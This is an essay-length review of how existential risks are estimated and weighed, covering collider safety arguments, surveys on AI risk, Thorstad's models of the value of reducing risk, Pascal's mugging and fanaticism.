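Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for illustration, which makes the risk a thousand times the report's figure. Their evidence that arguments often fail is quite good. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They have much less evidence for the chance of catastrophe when an argument fails. A mistake in a proof of safety doesn't create a danger, so that chance could be far lower than 1 in 1,000.

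Their main example comes from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people feared that it might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, and that the Moon and stars have survived them. One analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument had a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, more than a million times the limit it set on the annual risk.

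Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years. Our own planet's survival is poor evidence of safety, because even if such disasters were common, any observers would find themselves on a planet that had escaped. (The same problem weakens the argument from humanity's 3,000 centuries of survival.) When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument, they got a risk of less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original figure. The case shows that experts can overlook a serious flaw and that a flawed argument may still have the right conclusion.

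Several independent arguments protect against error better than one long argument. A later study of the Large Hadron Collider argued that microscopic black holes would evaporate, that even stable ones would be harmless unless they could quickly lose their electric charge, and that if both points were wrong, such black holes would already have destroyed dense stars. If each argument had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million.

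This correction raises very small probabilities but can lower larger ones. Suppose someone accepts Carlsmith's estimate of 10 per cent but sees a 30 per cent chance that his model is badly wrong, and would put the risk at 1 per cent if it were. Their overall estimate should be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1, or 7.3 per cent. Doubts about a model therefore have rather little effect on an estimate like this one, though they can enormously change the very small estimates for colliders.

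### Why averages and medians part

Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts, to estimate the probability of each of Carlsmith's six steps. He adapted the questions to cover only AI that escapes human control, and asked people to assume that someone builds human-level AI. The average answers were 97.2, 72.8, 62.5, 85.1, 57.0 and 87.2 per cent, which multiply to 18.7 per cent.

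Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each picked one person's answer to each of the six questions at random and multiplied the answers together. About half of the results were below 3 per cent, and about one in 20 was 50 per cent or more. A single low answer makes the product small, and high answers can't make up for it because a probability can't exceed 1. Bates's headline figure, 1.6 per cent, is the geometric mean of the results (the 5,000th root of their product). He concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

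That may be true, but 1.6 per cent is the wrong number for a cost-benefit analysis. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.01, 1 or 20 per cent. The median is 1 per cent, the geometric mean is about 0.6 per cent and the ordinary mean is 7 per cent. Among 3,000 planets, 1,000 at each level of risk, an average of 0.1, 10 and 200 would be destroyed, or about 210 in all. That is 7 per cent of the planets, which matches the ordinary mean. Using the median would give a total of only 30. On our planet, a safeguard that cut the risk by a tenth, whatever its level, would save an expected 57 million lives, and nearly all of that benefit comes from the possibility that the risk is 20 per cent.

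The geometric mean is also very sensitive to the lowest answers. Bates changed every answer of 0 per cent to 1 per cent so that he could convert it to odds, assuming that people had written 0 to mean "almost certainly not". Changing those answers to 0.01 per cent instead would have lowered his headline figure while barely affecting the ordinary mean. Mixing different people's answers at random also removes any tendency for people optimistic about one step to be optimistic about the others. When he asked people directly for the overall risk, the average was 23.2 per cent, slightly above the product of the steps.

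Bates acknowledges that the ordinary mean of his simulations is much higher than 1.6 per cent. He advises finding out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world, which is sensible whichever average people use. If research showed the risk was only 0.01 per cent, a government could spend most of the money on something else.

Expected value calculations use the mean of the risks that a person considers possible, weighted by how plausible she finds each one. Averaging all forecasters equally can give a different result. If nine forecasters put a risk at 0.1 per cent and one puts it at 99.99 per cent, their average is about 10 per cent, but a minister who finds the tenth forecaster unconvincing should give that estimate much less than a tenth of the weight. She can't simply use the median either. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent is the estimate from the middle of the group,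 and her own figure should be higher if she takes the more worried forecasters at all seriously.

### The public figures of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic said publicly that AI might kill everyone within a decade. Harford reports that one of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance above 10 per cent. The panel of experts had estimated a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger's figure is more than five times as high, for a worse event in less time.

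The next day, Scribner (2026) collected other people's figures in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Yampolskiy had given 99.99 per cent, Elon Musk about 20, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei between 10 and 25, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton between 10 and 20. LeCun gave no number but thought AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

These people were estimating different outcomes. Scribner notes that some use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. An estimate's meaning can also change as others repeat it. Scribner describes Amodei's figure as the chance of a catastrophic outcome, but the post that launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook describes his 25 per cent as the chance of human extinction.

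None of the figures came with a calculation that readers could check. Hinton, after giving his own estimate, told CNN that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". Yampolskiy argues that nobody can keep a self-improving AI under control for ever. But his estimate of 99.99 per cent leaves only about a 1 in 10,000 chance that this argument is wrong, unless disaster is almost certain even if he is mistaken. That is more confidence than the collider's physicists could justify. Hubinger and Amodei work at a company that tests AI models before releasing them, so they may have evidence that outsiders lack. If so, publishing it would help governments much more than giving another estimate.

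## How much future value survives realistic assumptions about risk

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that believing extinction is quite likely undermines the belief, usually held by the same people, that preventing it is enormously valuable. If humanity faces a one in six risk this century and a similar risk in every later one, it will probably die out fairly soon whatever anyone does now. Preventing extinction once would then secure only a tiny part of the 10¹⁶ lives in the longtermist calculation. Thorstad accepts total utilitarianism and expected-value reasoning for the sake of argument, so he and the longtermists disagree mainly about arithmetic and forecasts.

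### Why one rescue is worth at most a century

The basic model, from Toby Ord's *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014), assumes that every century of survival has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk of extinction *r*, and nothing has value after extinction. In this model, the value of reducing existential risk is large but not overwhelming. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) develops the model further.

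1. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + …, which adds up to *v*/*r*. With a risk of one in six, that is six centuries.
2. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*.
3. The action is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*.

Since *f*, the fraction of this century's risk removed, can't be more than 1, even removing all of the risk is worth only one century of value. This result doesn't depend on the level of risk. Halving a risk of 20 per cent is worth the same as halving a risk of 2 per cent, because when the risk is higher there is more of it to remove but a shorter expected future to save.

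The hypothetical $10 billion programme lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points, which is about 0.0006 of the total risk if that risk is one in six. With 10¹⁰ lives in each century, the programme saves about 6 million expected lives at about $1,700 each, compared with 10¹² at 1 cent each under the simple longtermist sum. It still saves more than twice as many lives as bednets would for the same money. But to match bednets, it now has to cut the absolute risk by at least 1 in 24,000, whereas 1 in 4 billion was enough under the simple sum.

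If the programme instead cuts risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is more valuable when the risk is lower. At a constant risk of 1 per cent per century, the same cut of 0.01 points would save 100 million expected lives. Longtermists who stress how dangerous the world is may therefore be weakening their own case, although it could also be easier to take 0.01 points off a large risk than off a small one.

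Relaxing the assumptions raises the estimate, but not to the original figure. The programme saves 36 million lives if the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. It saves about the same number if it cuts the risk by the same fraction in every future century, and about 400 million if value grows with the square of time. Some effects will last much less than a century. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, gives the example of a law limiting computing power for AI that a new government repeals after five years. If the danger is spread evenly over the century, such a law can affect only a twentieth of that danger.

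### The time of perils

Longtermists can escape this result if the risk is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing. This is the "time of perils" hypothesis, named after a passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose the danger lasts *N* centuries, including this one, and the risk in every later century is *s*. If a programme takes *a* off this century's risk, the gain is

*av* × [(1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ)/*r* + (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × (1 − *s*)/*s*]

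The first part in the brackets counts the dangerous centuries. The second is the chance of surviving the rest of the danger times the expected number of safe centuries afterwards. The table applies the formula to the programme, with a risk of one in six until the danger ends.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 84 million | 24 million | 9 million | 6 million |
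| 1 in 1,000 | 830 million | 200 million | 37 million | 6 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 830 billion | 190 billion | 31 billion | 140 million |

If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to one in a million, the programme saves nearly as many lives as in the simple longtermist calculation. Thorstad compares a short dangerous period to a weekend on which you have a 20 per cent chance of dying each day, with a long and happy life to follow if you survive. It would make sense to spend a great deal on surviving the weekend. If the same danger lasted a year, you would almost certainly die anyway, and it would probably make more sense to enjoy the time you had.

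He concludes that the dangerous period must be short and the later risk very low. The last row suggests that these conditions can partly make up for each other. Even after 20 dangerous centuries, a later risk of one in a million gives 31 billion expected lives, at about 30 cents per life.

### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

Sagan hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power, and Ord hopes that civilisation will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds that both ideas lack detail. For example, if a country with a twentieth of the world's people came to care about everyone, its reason to prevent extinction would grow only twentyfold. If the risk fell by the same factor, it would still be almost 1 per cent per century.

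Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that growing wealth gives people more reason to be cautious, as in Jones's model, so they should spend more on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk may rise for several centuries before falling towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he objects that the model ties risk to consumption, while most pessimists fear new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a system that pushes asteroids away from the Earth could push them towards it. The result also requires society to spend the right amount on safety, and each country would prefer to leave that spending to others. This objection is especially hard for longtermists to answer, because they often complain that the world neglects existential risk.

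Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural hazards make up very little of Ord's total risk estimate. A hostile AI or engineered disease that reached everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars too. Settlements around distant stars would be much safer, because even light takes years to travel between them. Thorstad replies that people won't build these for many millennia. At a risk of one in six per century, humanity would have about a 1 in 80 million chance of surviving 10,000 years.

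*High risk, low reward* sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the period of high existential risk. This is a large omission because AI accounts for more than half of Ord's estimate of total existential risk. Carl Shulman makes the argument in a comment on the forum post *The discount rate is not zero*. He expects cheap detection and sterilisation to stop pandemics, and AI systems to enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He thinks humanity is more than 50 per cent likely to reach such a state, and puts the risk after that at about one in a million per century.

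Another reader thought that hostile AI would still carry a risk of 1 to 5 per cent per century. Shulman answered that any newcomer would face trillions of trustworthy AIs already in control of the available resources. This seems reasonable if the first powerful AIs are trustworthy, but that is the main uncertainty. A world policed so firmly might also be stuck with bad values, as MacAskill and Assadi fear, which would make its long future worth less.

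The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that AI may be a danger humanity faces only once, because the risk might not recur if superintelligence is impossible or if people survive its arrival. Taking AI's 10 percentage points out of Ord's one in six leaves a risk of about 1 in 15 for every later century, and the programme then saves about 15 million lives instead of 6 million. The estimate would return to billions only if AI also removed most of the other risks.

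### Three corrections to longtermist estimates

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applies similar reasoning to published figures. He starts with Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives (10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶). The calculation treats this as a cut in cumulative risk, the total over a billion years, rather than in period risk, such as the risk in one century. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting a billion years at a constant risk, that risk would have to be below about 2 in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than many longtermists think it is now.

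A tiny change in total risk can therefore require a huge change in the risk in every century. People today can't control most of those centuries, so later generations would have to cooperate. If one generation runs a one in ten risk, 100,000 others would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million. But this correction matters only if the danger continues. If nearly all the risk falls in this century, the cumulative risk is almost the same as this century's risk, and Bostrom's calculation is roughly right.

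Thorstad next corrects for background risk, the danger from everything a project does not address. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1 per cent, assuming that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. The table uses one of their three models, in which the biological risk is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 7,000 per century.

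| Cost per year of life saved | Original estimate | Total risk of 1% per century | Total risk of 20% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut lasts for all centuries | $18–50 | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 |
| Cut lasts for this century only | – | $1,800–5,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

Thorstad's benchmark is $100 per year of life, roughly what the best global health charities achieve. The project easily beats this if the cut in risk is permanent and the total risk is 1 per cent, but it falls far short if the cut lasts only a century, even at this lower risk. Whether a safeguard keeps working after this century therefore matters as much as the total risk, but cost-effectiveness estimates seldom address it.

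The third correction is about population. Longtermists often calculate how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support, whereas demographers ask how many children people are likely to have. If fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. William MacAskill's estimate of how many people could still live on Earth is about two million times higher. On the lower projection, even if there were no background risk, the programme would save 2 to 3 million future people and 820,000 living ones, making it only slightly better than bednets.

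Thorstad doubts predictions that groups with large families, or technology that makes raising children easier, will reverse the decline in fertility. He argues that fertility is falling even in the groups where it is highest, and that washing machines and disposable nappies did not stop the decline. These are good reasons to doubt that the population will grow to fill the Earth, but much weaker reasons to be confident about birth rates a thousand years from now.

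Even if humanity expands through space very fast, preventing extinction might not be the better use of money. Christian Tarsney compared spending a million dollars on preventing extinction with spending it on global health, assuming that humanity will eventually spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light. Preventing extinction did better if the later risk was below 1.34 per cent per century. If each colony needs a thousand years to grow before its people move on to a star five light years away, as Thorstad supposes, the risk has to be below 0.145 per cent per century.

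Falling populations also affect Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars, which assumes that the population would recover. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden accept the ethics but dispute that assumption, according to the forum summary *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*. If the population never recovered, a war that killed half of humanity might also prevent half of all future lives, so preventing smaller disasters would matter far more than longtermists usually suppose.

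### Extinction risk as a discount rate

Economists had been using a version of Thorstad's model for years. The Stern Review, a 2006 study of climate change for the British government, rejected discounting future wellbeing just because it comes later, but discounted it by 0.1 per cent a year to allow for the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy it. That implies humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, but less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 5,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. At this rate, the expected future is about a thousand years long, and the programme saves about 10 million lives.

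The figure was a modelling assumption, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks it is at least ten times too high. *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare* (Ng, 2018) argues for a rate below 0.01 per cent a year, which would make the expected future at least 10,000 years long and raise the programme's value to 100 million lives or more. Ng offers little direct evidence for the lower rate. He says the risk can stay small if people act responsibly over the next century or two, especially once they have settled space, but this comes close to assuming that the time of perils will end.

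*The discount rate is not zero* takes the opposite side, arguing that old threats will linger, new ones will appear, and dangerous technology will become easier to obtain. Yet its estimate that humanity has 8,200 years left is close to the 10,000 years that Ng's upper limit implies. With either figure, the programme would be roughly 30 to 40 times as good as bednets if it cuts the risk by 1 in 10,000, but worse than bednets if it cuts the risk by 1 in a million.

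Ng also objects to treating extinction risk only as a discount rate. A higher risk of extinction makes ordinary investments in the future less worthwhile, but it can make prevention more worthwhile. If a bushfire threatens your house, for example, you have less reason to redecorate but more reason to clear the dry brush around it. In *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (2016), Ng finds that the net effect can go either way. In Thorstad's basic model, if an action removes a fixed fraction of the risk, the two effects cancel exactly.

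### A modest credence in lasting safety

Thorstad's critics argue that nobody should be certain of a constant risk. When the risk is uncertain, we have to average the expected lengths of the future, rather than the risks. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be one in six per century for ever or one in a million. The expected future is six centuries in the first case and a million in the second, so the average is about 500,000 centuries. Averaging the risks instead would give a risk of about 8 per cent per century and an expected future of 12 centuries.

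The climate economist Martin Weitzman found a similar result for discount rates. If Stern's annual rate of 0.1 per cent and Ng's of 0.01 per cent are equally credible, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18 per cent, the same as under a constant rate of 0.017 per cent. Over longer periods, the equivalent constant rate gets closer to the lower estimate, because a world with the higher rate probably won't last.

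In the discussion *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a reader of Muñoz Morán's report treats every constant risk per century between 0 and 100 per cent as equally likely. Humanity then has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the first century and a 1 in 100 chance of surviving 99 centuries, but the expected length of the future is infinite. This is because the assumption gives enough weight to risks very close to zero, so the infinite result is little evidence of how safe the future will be.

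Even a small chance of lasting safety can change the result. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a credence of 5 or 10 per cent. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the danger ends after two centuries and leaves a risk of one in a million, the programme saves about 42 billion expected lives. If the programme cut risk by only 1 in a million, it would still beat bednets as long as the chance of lasting safety were above about 1 in 3,400. To defend his conclusion in that case, Thorstad would need good reason to think the chance is lower, and his criticisms of the arguments for safety don't establish that. Whether people should act on such small credences is a separate question.

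The reply works only if safety is nearly complete and lasts. With a 5 per cent chance of reaching safety and a later risk of 1 in 1,000, the programme is worth only about 47 million lives. The programme must also help humanity reach safety, rather than just prevent extinction for a while. Another commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* imagines a project that removes all risk of extinction for ten years but postpones the catastrophe by only a second. For ten billion people, that second amounts to about 317 years of life.

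### Whether losing several orders of magnitude matters

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) assumes a 10 per cent chance that near-zero risk is achievable and a 10 per cent chance that nothing else would destroy humanity first. Together, these assumptions reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of 100, and a 1 per cent chance of a very large population reduces it by another factor of 100. He considers these reductions trivial compared with an estimate of 10⁵² future lives.

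That is true of an estimate of 10⁵² future lives, but not of every longtermist estimate. With 10¹⁶ lives and a one-in-a-million reduction in risk, the simple sum gives 10 billion lives saved. Dividing by both factors of 100 leaves 1 million, fewer than bednets would save. The reply therefore works only with a larger reduction in risk or a future that includes space settlement or digital minds, which Greaves and MacAskill had tried not to rely on.

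Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that a civilisation might create enormous value before it died out, perhaps by running huge numbers of happy digital minds. This would avoid Thorstad's limit even if humanity never became safe for long, because later centuries would be worth far more than this one. But it would have to happen soon, because at a risk of one in six per century, humanity has a 40 per cent chance of surviving five centuries and only a 3 per cent chance of surviving twenty.

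A commenter on the post accepts that these replies may work but thinks they change the argument. The familiar version assumes only dangerous technology and a large future population. The new one also assumes a technology, probably advanced AI, that could make humanity safe from everything else. People who doubt that such AI is possible can accept the familiar version but have much less reason to accept the new one.

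## Whether tiny probabilities of enormous stakes should decide

If 10¹⁶ future lives depend on humanity's survival, a 10-billion-dollar programme with a 1 in 4 billion chance of preventing extinction does as much expected good as spending the same money on bednets. Some people could accept both numbers and still think it absurd to choose the programme, because they object to letting such a small probability decide anything, however much is at stake.

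### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if they doubt that God exists, because belief might bring eternal happiness. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite loss can outweigh it. A common reply is that some other god might punish the same belief, so believing also risks an infinite loss.

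In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described a similar problem with finite rewards and named it Pascal's mugging. Bostrom turned it into a dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back something better tomorrow. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward, eventually to 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days of life.

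Suppose a mugger promises Pascal 10¹⁸ happy days in exchange for his wallet, and Pascal would give up the wallet for 10 happy days. He should then hand it over if the chance that the mugger will keep the promise is more than 1 in 10¹⁷. At 1 in 10¹⁶, Pascal's expected gain is 100 days. If Pascal says the chance is only 1 in 10²⁰, the mugger can promise 10²² days, which brings the expected gain back to 100 days.

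Larger promises won't sway Pascal if his credence in them falls at least as fast as they grow. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that it should, because very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of vast numbers of others. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who applied this rule strictly would go on disbelieving a claim to be in that position despite overwhelming evidence. The rule would also count against the longtermist claim that people alive today are in such a position.

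Philosophers call the general view behind the mugging "fanaticism". Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the view that, for any finite value and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is some larger finite value such that getting the larger value with that probability is better than getting the smaller one for certain. *Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism* gives the example of a potion that has a one in a billion chance of giving you a happy life of a trillion years and otherwise kills you immediately. The potion offers 1,000 expected years, so someone who maximises expected years of happy life should drink it.

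### Whether AI risk is a mugging

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the AI safety community for reasoning that resembles Pascal's wager. By this reasoning, extinction is unimaginably bad because it prevents every future life, physical or simulated, so reducing existential risk should always be everyone's top priority, however small the risk. They think this argument drives some people's conviction that AI risk should come first.

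Many people who worry about AI can answer that they don't believe the probability is tiny. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent is about 1 in 260, and people take precautions against much smaller risks of death. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1 per cent risk to billions of living people would justify drastic measures. They object that nobody has good evidence for the 1 per cent, which is a separate objection from the one about Pascal.

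But one person may not be able to do much about a large risk. Suppose the risk from AI is 10 per cent and a billion dollars of safety work would remove a hundredth of it, as Greaves and MacAskill assume. The billion dollars would then cut the risk by 1 in 1,000. If the effect is proportional, a donor who gives 1,000 dollars cuts it by one in a billion, the same odds as the potion. Among people now alive, the gift still saves 8.2 expected lives, compared with 0.25 for bednets, so the long shot has the higher expected value even without counting future generations.

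A million such donors would together have a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone, and acting on that chance no longer sounds fanatical. This is a good reason for governments and large foundations not to dismiss the work as a Pascal's mugging. The argument is weaker for a single donor, because her decision doesn't affect whether the others give.

In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) recalls telling colleagues in 2000 that an upper limit of 2 in 100,000 on the chance of a collider destroying the Earth was not reassuring, because it allowed for about 100,000 expected deaths, or roughly 10¹³ if future people count. Kent nevertheless warns against being swayed too quickly by the product of a tiny probability and an enormous impact. Kent says we should first have defensible bounds on both, and look for other hypotheses whose product is as large or larger. The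 offer in Pascal's mugging fails this last test because anyone can invent a bigger one.

### Fifty thousand good trades

It is surprisingly hard to reject fanaticism without accepting something else that seems wrong. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives an example. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that has a 99.9 per cent chance of giving you ten years. You accept, and he offers more trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

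| Trades made | Years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them you will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that the problem doesn't depend on these numbers or on expected value theory.

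1. Start with any finite good that you would get for certain.
2. Suppose that a big enough increase in the size of a good can always make up for a slight decrease in its probability.
3. Then there is a series of trades, each better than the last, that brings the probability as close to zero as we like.
4. If A is better than B whenever A is better than something that is better than B, the last ticket is better than the first.

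The conclusion is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Avoiding it requires rejecting step 2 or step 4. Beckstead and Thomas call rejecting step 2 timidity, because it means that at some point even an unlimited gain can't compensate for a tiny extra risk. Rejecting step 4 means ranking options inconsistently, so that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Someone with these preferences might pay for each trade and then pay again to get the original ticket back.

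The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) responds that people managed without formal decision theory for most of history and can set it aside when values become huge. That is a fair reason not to follow a formula to absurd conclusions. But the person on the deathbed still has to stop trading at some point, and treating the theory as optional doesn't help her choose that point.

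### Wilkinson's defence

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism for moral choices. In his main example, you can give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly save one life, or to research on running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the distant future. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but your gift has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson thinks giving to the research is better, even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

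He knows that this seems wrong to most people, and replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was one in a million. These results are a good reason to distrust the feeling that a 1 per cent risk is negligible. They are weaker evidence that we are wrong to ignore a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, since treating that as zero would rarely lead to a mistake.

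Wilkinson's most original argument concerns events that nobody can change. Suppose a woman rejects fanaticism and prefers saving one life for certain to a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of lives, however large. She cares about the total value of the world, and she is uncertain how much happiness and suffering there was in the ancient Indus Valley. If this uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, the long shot is at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some totals. Under almost any theory of rational choice, she should then take the long shot. Yet she knows that if she learned what had happened in the Indus Valley, she would prefer the safe option, whatever the facts turned out to be. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

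This works only if the uncertainty is very wide. With a suitable distribution, its spread must be at least the value of the safe option divided by the probability that the long shot succeeds. If the safe option saves one life and the long shot has a one-in-a-billion chance, the spread must be at least a billion lives. Our uncertainty about one Bronze Age civilisation can't be that wide, but our uncertainty about the rest of the universe can. For a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the spread must be at least 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Christian Tarsney argues that our uncertainty about distant planets is wide enough to favour many bets with a one-in-a-billion chance, and probably some with longer odds. If he is right, the donor to AI safety has a reason to take her long shot that doesn't commit her to paying muggers.

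### What fanaticism costs

Fanaticism conflicts with principles that are almost as hard to give up. A St Petersburg gamble gives you a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. But every prize is finite, so whatever you won, you would exchange it for a new ticket. The gamble is then better than each of its possible outcomes, which makes little sense. Beckstead and Thomas show that any fanatical theory has this problem or a worse one, whether or not it uses expected values.

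A fanatic will also prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good, if an infinite good is better than a finite one. Suppose our descendants are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. They could build a finite utopia, but if they were fanatical, they would spend almost everything on looking for infinite value for as long as they had the slightest doubt. For now, fanaticism might not change much in practice, since preventing extinction could be the best way to secure either kind of good. But it would change the reasons for what we do. For example, the main reason not to smoke would be to live long enough for someone to discover how to give you infinite value.

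### Ignoring very small probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended the idea. Monton argues that maximising expected value works well on average over enough repetitions, but nobody lives long enough to repeat a one in a billion bet until a win is likely. Wilkinson replies that countless people's decisions affect how well the world goes, so the bets average out across them. That is plausible for separate medical charities but much less so for extinction, because everyone who funds the same safeguard succeeds or fails together.

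Ignoring every outcome below a probability threshold gives nonsense if we describe outcomes finely enough. Ten more years of life could go in billions of slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and we can't ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. Their version still gives a strange result near the threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one. If the chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives rose to 1.1 in 100,000, those lives would count again and could decide the choice.

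Whether a chance meets the threshold also depends on whose decision we consider. A billion-dollar fund with a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing extinction passes easily, but the chance that any one of its million donors makes the difference is far below 1 in 100,000. If they all ignore their own chance, nobody pays for a project that they agree is worthwhile. The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine longtermism, and this seems right for the larger estimates. But ignoring them would defeat a case that depended on a 1 in 4 billion reduction in risk.

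### Putting a limit on value

Another way to stop the devil's trades is to say that value has an upper limit, so that beyond some point more happy years or lives hardly make an outcome better. Suppose the value of saving *n* lives is

*n* / (*n* + 10¹⁰)

This value is roughly proportional to the number of lives saved when that number is small, and it never exceeds 1. Saving 2.5 million people with bednets is worth about 0.00025, while saving 10¹⁶ is worth almost exactly 1. The programme therefore has to cut the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 4,000 to beat bednets, instead of 1 in 4 billion. If we replace 10¹⁰ in the formula with 10¹⁴, the threshold becomes about 1 in 40 million. The limit avoids fanaticism, but the choice between the programme and bednets now depends on where we set it, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle that.

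A limit on the value of the whole world has odder effects. If distant galaxies already contain enough happy people to bring the universe close to the maximum, ending poverty on Earth would add almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas add that a limit can also encourage gambles on unlikely possibilities. They imagine historians in a utopia who are almost sure that the past was wonderful but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If the past was good, the world is already near the limit, so helping everyone now adds very little. It might be better to choose a policy that helps just a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

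### Shrinking weakly supported estimates

One can also keep expected value theory but distrust the numbers that people put into it. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten projects would each save 100 lives, and the estimates for them are unbiased but have random errors with a standard deviation of 30. The highest estimate will average about 146, so a funder who picks the most promising project will usually be disappointed. With 100 projects, the highest estimate averages about 175. The noisiest estimates are also the most likely to be the highest, which should worry anyone who chose AI safety because its estimated value was a trillion times that of bednets.

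The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation and give less weight to estimates that could be badly wrong. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, recommended this to donors in 2011. Suppose a donor expects from past experience that charities save an average of 2 lives per 10,000 dollars, with a standard deviation of 1. If this prior and the error in a new estimate both follow a bell curve, the weight on the estimate is 1/(1 + *s*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of its error.

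| | Estimated lives saved | Standard deviation of error | Weight on estimate | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Speculative project | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 1 in a million | 2.001 |

The speculative project falls from 400 times as good as bednets to slightly worse than them. This also explains why Pascal can ignore the mugger, whose word is almost no evidence.

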